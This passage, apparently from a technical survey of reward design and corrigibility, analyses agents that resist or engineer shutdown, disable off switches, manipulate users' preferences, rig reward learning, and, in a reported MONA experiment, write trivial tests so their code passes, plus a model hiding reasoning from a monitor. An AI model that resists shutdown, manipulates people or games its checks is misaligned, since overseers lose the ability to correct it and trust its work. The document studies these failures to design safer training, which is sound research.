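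Philosophers have also questioned how general the drive is. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* is an early source for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to adopt some of the same means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an analysis by Gallow, who finds that randomly selected desires bias an agent's choices but don't guarantee them. One of the biases is towards preserving desires, so the analysis weakens Omohundro's conclusion without reversing it. *The Veto Variable*'s argument about shutdown doesn't depend on a general tendency. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent early reduces how much of the goal it achieves.

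Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Before the agent abandons a goal, it has not failed to take any required means, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own, so abandoning the goal is never instrumentally irrational. The online comment *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal* adds that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and can be rational for that reason.

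This objection is to generalizing from current-reward agents to rational agents in general. It doesn't change what the agents on the grid do. A current-reward agent, by definition, chooses the plan with the highest total reward under its present function, and when it foresees changes to that function, that plan avoids the user.

### Why Q-learning may overlook a change that SARSA anticipates

Designers may get one form of current-reward agent or the other without intending to, depending on how they train it. Q-learning and SARSA are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

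Q-learning: r + γ × max over actions a of Q(s′, a)

SARSA: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. The Q-learning update is calculated as if the agent will take the best action in s′, even if it doesn't, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes.

Suppose the greenhouse owner leaves the picking reward in place but takes over the controls in the afternoon and makes the robot sweep, which earns nothing. Without discounting, Q-learning gives meeting the owner a value of 6, the value of picking, and hiding a value of 5, so the robot meets the owner. SARSA gives meeting the owner a value of 0, because the robot sweeps afterward, so the robot hides. For Q-learning's estimate to be right, the robot must sometimes have been able to pick after meeting the owner, since the convergence proof for Q-learning requires it to try every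 action in every state infinitely often.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning converges to the values it would have learned if nobody had altered its actions. They also show that SARSA's behaviour depends on how a′, the next action in its update, is chosen. In what they call empirical SARSA, a′ is the action actually taken, and the agent takes later interventions into account. In virtual SARSA, a′ is a fresh draw from the agent's own policy, and the agent ignores interventions, as Q-learning does.

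They tested these methods on two small grids, in 15 runs of 100 million training steps each. On one grid, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Empirical SARSA learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and virtual SARSA generally left it alone, though individual runs of virtual SARSA fluctuated. On the other grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Empirical SARSA avoided the whisky, but the other two drank it. So a method that ignores a supervisor's interventions can also ignore damage the agent does to itself.

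These experiments changed the agent's actions but not its reward function. Armstrong and O'Rourke find the same contrast when an agent switches to a new policy partway through. SARSA needs a corrective reward to learn the right values, but Q-learning does not. For changes to the reward function, Everitt and colleagues only suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore them and that some variants of SARSA may anticipate them.

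If a Q-learning robot keeps learning after the owner installs the sweeping reward, r includes points for sweeping, and these feed back into its estimates for the morning. The robot then learns to maximise the reward it actually receives. To get a current-reward agent, the designer must use the present reward function to score all the experience used in the updates, including experience from after the change.

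### People whose preferences change

The greenhouse owner replaces a reward function on purpose, but an agent that serves a person may change that person's preferences through its ordinary actions. Carroll and colleagues model this with a state for the outside world and a cognitive state, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge events. Each action can change both. Every cognitive state has its own reward function, which also scores events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. An event can therefore have several scores, and the designer must decide which to count.

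In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. A nudge leaves her energised at the next step, and doing nothing leaves her tired. Her scores are:

| Diana's state when judging | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | 10 | −100 |
| Energised | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Diana starts out tired and the trainer acts five times. The candidate objectives give different totals:

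| Objective | Whose scores count | Always do nothing | Always nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Diana as she was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Moment-by-moment reward | Diana as she is at each step | 50 | 300 |
| Final reward | Diana as she is at the end | 50 | 500 |
| Myopic reward, first step only | Diana as she is now | 10 | −100 |

Initial reward and myopic reward both leave tired Diana alone. Moment-by-moment reward and final reward both favour nudging her at every step.

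Moment-by-moment reward, which scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step, corresponds to reward as paid. Carroll and colleagues compare it to adding up clicks in a recommender system, and expect it to often reward unwanted influence. In the conspiracy-theory example, influencing the person increases total reward once there are more than two steps. They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can change from one to the other but not back. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, the best policy over a long enough period is to cause the change.

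Final reward gives the system even more freedom, because it ignores the person's earlier objections. Even with a single step, nudging is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth 10, because the energised Diana judges the nudge afterwards. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. A model trained this way may learn to win evaluators over by flattering them or hiding information.

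Initial reward, which applies one early function throughout, can still give an agent reason to influence people. It can lock them into their initial preferences. If Diana were energised at the start, the best policy by this objective would be to keep nudging her, and if she somehow became tired and asked to be left alone, the trainer would ignore her. Initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition keeps encouraging him to write, even though he now gives each step a score of −10.

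Carroll and colleagues count Derek's case as an incentive for influence because every optimal policy changes his preferences from what they would have been if the assistant had done nothing. It would not count under the definition used for the rocks-and-diamonds grid, because the change in his preferences is a side effect rather than a means to more reward. An objective that creates no incentive for influence under this narrower definition can therefore still reliably change a person's preferences.

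Myopic reward counts only the present step, so it rules out influence that takes time to raise reward. But some influence raises reward immediately. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a better response today than news does but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A myopic system chooses clickbait because it ignores this later effect, which a system that plans further ahead can take into account. Myopic systems may also be less capable, since they can't plan ahead.

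Diana and Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, have the same scores, and the actions have the same effects, so no formula can distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone. Someone who wants the trainer to nudge Diana but wants the other system to leave Bob alone needs information that the model doesn't contain. Adding the cognitive state to the ordinary state, the kind of step that made the procrastinator consistent, doesn't help here. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen an objective, an ordinary decision problem with the history included in the state can represent it, but their result doesn't determine which objective to choose.

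They also propose a more cautious objective, which allows only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. For Diana, this rules out all nudging, because each nudge leaves her tired self 110 points worse off than being left alone. They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Designers therefore have to choose between systems that may rarely act and systems that depend on contested judgements about which influence is acceptable.

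### Limits on how a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this model and agree that the cautious objective would often favour doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, but want designers to limit it. Their proposed system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only among policies that satisfy certain constraints.

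They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to general values. One constraint limits how much the layers conflict over time:

Σ γᵗ × (disagreement between the layers at step t) ≤ ε.

The disagreement is high when, for example, acting on a person's wants is incompatible with acting on their values. ε is the most disagreement the designer will tolerate. A trainer could use this to support nudging Diana if she valued fitness even while tired, but the two-state model doesn't include whether she does.

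Another constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back from their final state. Alone, it has much the same weakness as final reward. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he approves of having seen them, so the system that converted him satisfies the constraint. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system can shift someone's preferences and beliefs, which could rule out Bob's conversion. But a limit on the size of the shift cannot by itself distinguish his case from Diana's, because the numbers are the same in both. The designer still has to decide how much change to allow and in which direction.

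## Correcting the later reward so that the agent does not prepare for it

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose four changes to the reward that remove the wristband robot's motive for handing out extra wristbands. Three change which events the reward depends on. The fourth keeps the drinks reward and cancels its expected value when the robot moves to the bar.

### What would have happened under a default policy

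The robot's choices affect who has a wristband, so an attendee having one is a riggable event. The first method, the policy counterfactual, replaces it with the unriggable event that the attendee would have a wristband if the robot had followed a fixed default policy. In the example, this policy is to ask everyone for ID. Adults would then always get a wristband and minors never would, so the new event is equivalent to the attendee being an adult, which the robot cannot change.

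The robot does not see people's ages directly, so its expected reward for serving someone is

P(adult, given what the robot has seen) − P(minor, given what the robot has seen).

Suppose the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks like a minor, and no human removes it. The chance that this person is an adult is still only about 34%, so serving them would lose about a third of a point on average. The robot can no longer gain reward from a drink by giving out the extra wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot now gives wristbands and drinks to exactly the people it believes are adults.

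The default policy can be bad, because the robot never has to follow it. Its expected total under the original composite reward is −1. But it has to lead to sensible predictions about who would have a wristband if the robot followed it. If the default were to refuse everyone, an adult would have a wristband only if a human happened to check them. That would never be more than 1% likely, so the robot would serve nobody.

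The robot can also give up reward to learn about an event that it cannot change. With the paper's numbers, it never asks for ID if each guest buys three drinks or fewer. If each guest buys four, knowing whether each drink will bring +1 or −1 is worth more than the 1-point penalty for asking, so the robot asks everyone.

Another limitation is that the actual wristband no longer controls the robot. If a manager cut the wristband off a drunk adult, the robot would keep serving them, because they would still have one under the default policy.

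### Random checks that the robot cannot influence

The causal counterfactual applies when people want the actual event to control the agent. It uses two unriggable events, one that occurs only if the attendee gets a wristband and another that occurs only if they do not. In the example, these are "a human checked this person, who is an adult" and "a human checked this person, who is a minor". The agent earns 1 point for serving a checked adult, loses 1 for serving a checked minor, and earns nothing for serving anyone else.

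At the bar, the robot usually cannot tell whether a human has checked someone, because a check that finds no mistake leaves no trace. But it can still decide whom to serve by looking at wristbands. A checked minor would have lost their wristband, so everyone wearing one is either a checked adult or unchecked, and serving them can only gain the robot points. Serving someone without a wristband can only lose it points, because that person is either a checked minor or unchecked.

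At the door, the expected drinks reward is 2/300 for someone who looks like an adult and 1/300 for someone who looks like a minor. The robot's action doesn't change these values, because every human check ends with the correct wristband even if the robot made a mistake. The two sides of the later comparison, L(a) and L(b), are therefore equal, so who gets a wristband depends only on the early component.

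The method only works if the robot can never rule out a check. If it could watch the human inspectors, it would know that 99% of guests had gone unchecked, and it would have no reason to serve or refuse them.

The drinks reward also becomes very small. Serving someone who looked like an adult and has a wristband earns 2/299 on average, so a penalty of 0.01 points for pouring a drink would stop the robot from serving them. The designer could prevent this by multiplying the drinks reward by 100. The robot would stay careful at the door, because the later reward would still be the same for every action there.

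### Acting as if a human always checks

Armstrong and O'Rourke's third method, effective disbelief, makes an agent behave as if some unriggable event could never happen. Suppose an agent gets the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads. Its choices affect its reward only if the coin lands tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent certain of tails. In general, an agent whose reward is constant when the event occurs, and R otherwise, has the same best policies as an R-maximiser that considers the event impossible.

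The venue can use this by counting the whole composite reward only for attendees whom a human checks. The robot then acts as if humans checked everyone, although they still check only 1% of attendees. With the original reward, it became careful only if they checked more than 75%.

The expected totals under the three methods, with one drink per guest, are:

| Attendee looks like | Action at the door | Policy counterfactual | Causal counterfactual | Effective disbelief (if checked) |
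|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | Give a wristband | 100/300 | 1/300 | 1/3 |
| An adult | Refuse | 98/300 | 0 | 0 |
| An adult | Ask for ID | −100/300 | −298/300 | −1/3 |
| A minor | Give a wristband | −2/300 | −1/300 | −1/3 |
| A minor | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A minor | Ask for ID | −200/300 | −299/300 | −2/3 |

Effective disbelief affects every choice that involves the event, including whether to ask for ID. The penalty for asking now counts only in the 1% of cases where a human checks, as the penalty for mistakes already did. The expected penalty for asking is therefore 100 times smaller than before, relative to the expected penalty for a mistake. If the venue had already raised the mistake penalty above 3, the robot would now ask everyone for ID.

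### Cancelling the later value at the switch

The fourth method treats the move to the bar as a replacement of one reward function by another. Let R be the early reward function, R′ the drinks reward, and h the history just after the robot's decision at the door. At that point, the robot receives a corrective reward of

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h).

V*(R, h) is the best expected total under the old function, and V(R′, h) is the total the robot expects under the new one, given its own policy. These reward functions score whole histories, so V*(R, h) includes any penalties the robot has incurred at the door. The robot maximises R′ + C.

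The agent's policy is optimal for R up to the switch and for R′ afterwards (Theorem 17). Before the switch, the agent expects to gain V(R′, h) from the new function and to lose the same amount through C, which leaves only V*(R, h). After the switch, the agent has already received C, so only R′ can affect its choices.

For each attendee, the expected amounts are:

| Policy at the door | Early reward | Drinks reward | Correction for drinks | Total |
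|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for people who look like adults | −1/300 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/300 |
| Wristbands for everyone | −1/200 | 199/200 | −199/200 | −1/200 |

The careful policy is now better by 1/200 − 1/300 = 1/600. At the bar, the robot still serves people with wristbands, because it cannot get the correction back by refusing them.

*Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the same formula as a common framework for "indifference" methods. When people change an agent's reward, its policy or both, they can keep it from resisting or causing the change by giving it a compensatory reward equal to the value it expects without the change minus the value it expects with it.

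### How exact the correction must be

Armstrong and O'Rourke do not calculate how much error the correction can tolerate, but the limit follows from their numbers. Suppose the correction misses a share ε of the later value. Giving everyone a wristband then brings an extra ε × (199/200 − 1/2) in uncorrected drinks reward, at an early cost of 1/600. The robot gives everyone a wristband again if

ε > (1/600) / (99/200) = 1/297,

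or about 0.34%. If the correction misses 1%, for example, the careful policy has a total of about 0.0017 and giving everyone a wristband has a total of about 0.0050.

The correction can also be too large. If it exceeds the later value by more than 1/297, each wristband lowers the robot's expected total reward, so the robot refuses everyone, including people who look like adults. Suppose the venue deducts exactly 1 point per wristband at the switch. The robot then gives everyone a wristband if it expects guests to buy 1.01 drinks on average, and gives nobody one if it expects 0.99. The error would do no harm if it were the same for every attendee, with or without a wristband.

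Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the estimate used in the correction must match what the agent expects, even if the agent's model of the world is wrong. If the robot wrongly expects 1.2 drinks per wristband and the correction also assumes 1.2, the robot is still careful. The designer therefore has to read the agent's expectations accurately or have the agent calculate its own correction.

The agent also has no reason to protect the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the arrangement unstable because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) × V(R′, h), for some small ε. The agent would then have a small stake in the new function before the switch, and they think it would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes.

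For the wristband robot, the uncorrected share of the drinks reward, ε, must stay below 1/297. This limit is the reciprocal of the weight that would make the robot careful without a correction, because cutting the drinks reward to 1/297 of its value affects the robot's choices in the same way as multiplying the early component by 297. If each guest buys five drinks, the designer can leave only 1/1,485 uncorrected. If humans check a quarter of attendees and each guest buys one drink, a share of up to 1/9 is safe. No single small value of ε is therefore safe in every task.

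### Shutdown buttons and utility indifference

Compensating payments began as a way to keep an AI system from resisting control. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical AI whose makers do not fully know its motives, and a person ready to destroy it with explosives at the first sign of defection. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, and indifference was meant to remove that reason.

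*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a simpler case with a shutdown button. The agent has one utility function for its normal work and another that rewards shutting down once someone presses the button. The agent tries to prevent the press if shutdown brings too little utility, and tries to cause it if shutdown brings too much, perhaps by doing harm so that people will want to turn it off. Balancing the two utilities at the start is not a lasting fix, because an agent that is indifferent at first and then wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than before.

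They therefore analyse a payment that varies with the agent's action a:

f(a) = E[normal utility, given a and no press] − E[shutdown utility, given a and a press].

With this payment, the agent will not give up any normal utility to change the probability that someone presses the button. If someone does press it, the agent shuts down.

But the agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown behaviour working. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction machines and could make them stop safely when someone presses the button. If this takes any effort, the agent leaves the feature out. Machines that fail to stop lower the expected shutdown utility, but the compensation rises to make up the loss. Soares and colleagues consider this hard to fix because the compensation is central to the method.

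The second objection concerns an agent that gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can build a small arm that presses the button after tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press rises to 10. The correction to its reward then gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm, although the arm does not affect the coin.

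Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction does not reward this behaviour if the designer applies the correction when someone presses the button. V*(R, h) is the old function's value in the history that actually occurred. After tails that value is 0, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

How exact the balance must be depends on how much the agent loses by manipulating. The wristband robot's tolerance of 1/297 exists only because the robot loses a little at the door for a wrong wristband. Soares and colleagues note that the smaller the loss from manipulation, the closer to equal the two utilities must be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that care only about outcomes, not about whether they have tampered with the button. Under some further assumptions, such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it even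 slightly prefers what happens when the button is not pressed.

### Useful preparation and harmful preparation

An agent with a corrective reward does not prepare for its next task at all. Suppose the wristband robot can't serve anyone at the bar without clean glasses, and it loses 0.01 points per attendee if it fetches them while working at the door. A robot with the plain composite reward fetches them, but one with the corrective reward does not, because the glasses would raise V(R′, h) and lower C by the same amount, leaving only the loss from fetching them.

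The policy counterfactual avoids this because the robot still expects about 0.17 points per attendee from drinks, so it has a reason to fetch the glasses. Effective disbelief also gives it a reason to fetch them if the penalty for fetching, like the rest of the reward, counts only when a human checks. With the causal counterfactual, the robot expects only 0.005 points per attendee from drinks, so the designer would have to increase the drinks reward.

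The wiki article *utility indifference* describes a more general reply for shutdown, in which the agent gives fixed weights to two cases, such as 75% to working normally if the shutdown button is not pressed and 25% to shutting down if it is. The agent prepares for both because it acts as if the chance of a press were always 25%. However, if it evaluates each case by conditioning on whether the button is pressed, it can still benefit from the arm in the coin example.

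Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a version called causal indifference, which they credit to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The agent maximises

E[normal reward, if someone set the instruction to "continue"] + E[shutdown reward, if someone set it to "shut down"].

Each expectation is calculated as if the instruction were set from outside, so the agent's actions cannot change its probability. In the coin example, heads still has a probability of one half when the instruction is "continue", so the arm is useless. The agent also has a reason to build machines that can stop, because it plans for the case in which it has to stop them.

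Carey and Everitt prove that both methods can produce an agent that obeys shutdown requests, but under different conditions. Utility indifference requires that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier, since it will not take care to preserve that ability. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists at the start. Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human informed, so both also assume that an agent with no reason to influence the human will leave them well enough informed to request shutdown when they should.

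For the wristband robot, causal indifference would bring back the original problem, because handing out extra wristbands prepares the robot for the bar. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to a case where it stays at the door and a case where it moves to the bar. Door penalties count in both cases and drinks count in only one, so the early component has twice the weight of the later one, but it needs more than 297 times the weight.

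The venue wants the robot to prepare glasses but not customers. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a way to make this distinction by crediting an action only with effects that travel along chosen causal paths. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, and the method removes the agent's incentive to use that part as a means to more reward. If the venue marked wristbands as delicate, the robot could get credit for drinks it served thanks to the glasses, but not for those it served thanks to extra wristbands. But the designer would have to know in advance which paths are harmful.

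### Alternatives to a balanced payment

Recent work has mostly looked for alternatives to a balanced payment. *The Veto Variable* cites Soares and colleagues for the view that designing an agent that remains indifferent to correction is still an unsolved problem. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that Holtman's earlier method, which also cancels the expected effect of a goal change, runs into difficulty when the agent's world model includes the agent itself and the signals people send it.

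Hudson instead lets the agent refuse changes to its goal at no cost. For each action, it then receives the value that the action would have had under the old goal if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target, which is worth 10, or first make a detour to disable shutdown requests, which reduces the value to 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the totals are:

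| Route | Refuse shutdown requests | Accept shutdown requests |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 10 | 10.1 |
| Detour to disable requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent walks straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes. Hudson reports that the method worked in small grid worlds. Adding it to a language model's prompt also greatly reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. A remaining weakness is that the reward does not discourage the agent from blocking requests when it can do so without losing any reward.

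For the wristband robot, the result depends on which goal the designer transforms. If the old goal is the early component alone, the robot is careful at the door, as under Theorem 17. If it is the sum for the whole evening, the method preserves the robot's preferences among actions, including its preference for giving everyone a wristband.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues train agents to prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent may care how well it does in the time it has, but has no preference about when it shuts down. Hudson objects that the method can reduce performance and that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. In the wristband example, every course of events has two steps, so the method would not change the robot's choices.

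*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several separate rewards in a strict order of priority. The agent maximises the reward for its ordinary task only among the policies that do best on the safety rewards above it. If the whole early component came first, the wristband robot would be careful however many drinks it expected to sell. But if only the penalty for mistakes came first, it would ask everyone for ID, since no number of ID requests could outweigh even a tiny chance of a mistake.

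Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the case for accepting this loss is incomplete. Evidence that some current models resist shutdown in some tasks does not establish that they would resist it when their actions threatened a catastrophe. This objection does not apply to the wristband robot, whose bad behaviour follows directly from its reward.

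### Repeated changes and several agents

A single correction covers only one switch between reward functions. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) extends the method to agents whose reward functions may change at every step, and to groups of agents that can affect one another's changes.

In the main example, two self-driving cars practise on a cold track for a race in the tropics. When one of them skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and replace its reward for winning with a constant zero. They also compensate it so that it does not learn to avoid ice, a skill that would be no use in the real race. Each car is then indifferent to being braked but still gains when its rival is braked, so both cars learn to force each other onto the ice.

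Armstrong's solution is to compensate every agent for every change, including changes to the other agents' functions. The correction for each agent is

(its expected reward if all the old functions had stayed in force) − (its expected reward under the new ones).

Suppose the second car has a 40% chance of winning, which would rise to 100% if it forced the first car onto the ice:

| Car | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Correction | Total after |
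|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car, braked | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second car | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Neither car now gains from an interruption. If the reward is corrected this way at every change, each agent acts as if the present reward functions would never change again, much like a current-reward agent that ignores changes.

In the comments on the post, David Manheim objects that the designer needs to know a great deal about all the agents to calculate these payments, and that a new agent joining later could upset the balance. The calculation also requires a theory of how each agent would have acted under functions that are no longer in force. Armstrong's proof assumes such a theory, along with a definition of optimal behaviour for several agents at once.

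### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In all these cases, the designer already has the reward functions. An agent may instead have to learn its reward function from people while acting on what it has learned so far. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) distinguishes two properties such learning can have. Learning is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world already settle the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it.

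Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Either way, "white should win" and "black should win" each have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

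Armstrong and colleagues tested these differences in a small grid world, where an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", a stethoscope is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor", and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. If it asks neither, it gives each career half weight. A second agent uses a counterfactual reward, which is whatever the mother would say if the agent went to ask her. Judged by the mother's answer, the best policies they learned had these average rewards:

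| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its reward | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always says banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money directly | 9.9 |
| Both always say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
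| Equally likely to say either, but always agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

When both parents always say "doctor", the standard agent can predict the answer but avoids asking. Until it asks, its reward is an equal mix of the two reward functions, so the money is worth 4.9 after the step penalty, and asking would make the money worthless. When the parents always disagree, the agent can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it would still ask the mother if doing so carried an extra penalty of 1 under both reward functions. Asking her is then worse under either function, but it leads to the one that is easier to satisfy. An agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function.

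The counterfactual agent's reward works like the policy counterfactual for wristbands, and the same construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an instruction in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope contains in an hour can write its own and put it inside. Changing the contents does not help the agent if it must instead maximise the reward function people would have written had they never turned it on.

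They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward, if the designer allows a large enough set of possible environments. The counterpart may use different reward functions. The agent's behaviour in the chess example would therefore also be optimal for some fixed reward, but one that nobody intended, so the result does not make the manipulation acceptable.

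Like the policy counterfactual, uninfluenceable learning limits what people can change later. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence about the reward, including what "asking" and "parent" mean.

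## Training each step on its own reward

A corrective reward cancels the later reward that an early action would bring. Myopic training leaves the rewards unchanged but gives an action no credit for reward from later steps. Drink sales at the bar then have no effect on what the wristband robot learns to do at the door, so it cannot learn to hand out wristbands as preparation for selling drinks.

At the door, only the early component counts, so the robot gives wristbands to people who look like adults and refuses everyone else. At the bar, it serves people with wristbands. Each stage meets its own goal, and nobody has to estimate the value of the later stage, which a corrective reward would require.

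The designer does have to make sure the training program credits each reward or penalty to the action that caused it, however late it arrives. Suppose the venue still checks people at the door but adds up the robot's penalties at closing time. A robot that plans for the whole evening would behave the same, but myopic training would no longer connect the penalties with decisions at the door, so a robot trained that way would have no reason to be careful there.

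Myopic training also removes the incentive to prepare, even when preparation is useful. The greenhouse robot waters every bed and averages 7 points for the day instead of 9. The wristband robot no longer fetches clean glasses for the bar.

Myopic training is equivalent to a discount factor (γ) of 0. Raising γ can make the robot fetch the glasses again, but no value makes it both fetch them and be careful at the door. If fetching them loses the robot 0.01 points per attendee, as before, it does so only if γ is above about 0.012, but once it has them, it is careful at the door only if γ is below about 0.003.

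### Replacing later reward with a forecast

In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep the training myopic and get foresight from somewhere else. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, which can be a person or another program, forecasts how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. The agent receives this forecast immediately, as an extra reward called approval. In state s, the three kinds of training favour the action a that maximises:

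| Training | What the action maximises |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(s, a) + expected later rewards |
| Myopic | r(s, a) |
| MONA | r(s, a) + approval(s, a) |

The training then works as follows:

1. The agent works through the whole task, as in ordinary training.
2. The overseer scores each action by how much it seems to help with what comes next, without seeing what it actually led to.
3. The training program cuts the record of the task into single steps and adds the overseer's score to each step's reward.
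4. The program updates the agent as if each step were a complete task.

A discount factor scales all later rewards in the same way, but an overseer can approve of one kind of preparation and not another. If the overseer gives the wristband robot 0.02 points per attendee for fetching glasses and nothing for extra wristbands, the robot fetches the glasses and stays careful.

The result depends on what the overseer forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the best later reward the agent could obtain, MONA finds the best policy for the original total. They offer this as evidence that myopic training can perform well, but the wristband robot's best policy for that total is to give everyone a wristband. Forecasting from a careful robot's behaviour would not prevent this. A careful robot also serves anyone wearing a wristband, so giving one to someone who looks like a minor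 would still raise the forecast from 1/300 to 298/300. The overseer has to judge whether the venue would want that person to have a wristband, and ignore how many points the wristband would bring.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The wristband robot's strategy is an example, because an extra wristband brings no reward until the robot serves its wearer. Applying the path test of Everitt and colleagues, they also find that ordinary training gives an agent an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, reward and approval. An agent trained with MONA could still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by setting up a future action.

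### Writing the tests and then the code

The most detailed experiment has two stages. First, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a description of a programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes code to solve the problem, and the code is run on those tests. This imitates a situation in which people can't fully judge an AI system's work and rely on the system to help evaluate it.

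The early component is a score from 0 to 1 for the tests, with small deductions for formatting errors or the wrong number of tests. A second copy of Gemini, which does not change during training, gives each test 1 point if its input is valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. Its instructions include nothing about whether the tests cover the whole problem. The later component is the share of the tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The early component has a tenth of the weight of the later one.

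These numbers are enough to apply the takeover condition. In one problem, the code had to sort a list. If all ten tests use a list that is already in order, code that returns the list unchanged will pass. Returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than calling Python's sorting function, which saves 0.016 points. Because of the weighting, the easy tests are worth writing unless they reduce the test score by more than 0.16. They are valid and correct, so they lose no points under the stated criteria. A model that might otherwise fail some of its tests gains even more from making them easy.

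Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, on 649 problems, and kept another 500 for evaluation. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the choice of tests. The test score served as the approval, since tests contribute only indirectly to working code. Each problem came with ten to twenty reliable tests that were not used in the training reward. The model was already good at simple programming, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

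Ordinary training earned a higher training reward than MONA but did worse on the reliable tests. Both kinds of agent made fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps, but their tests had already begun to differ. When asked to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a text containing only a space. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent responded to the sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and returning the input unchanged, while the MONA agent sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test and wrote code that always returned the same value.

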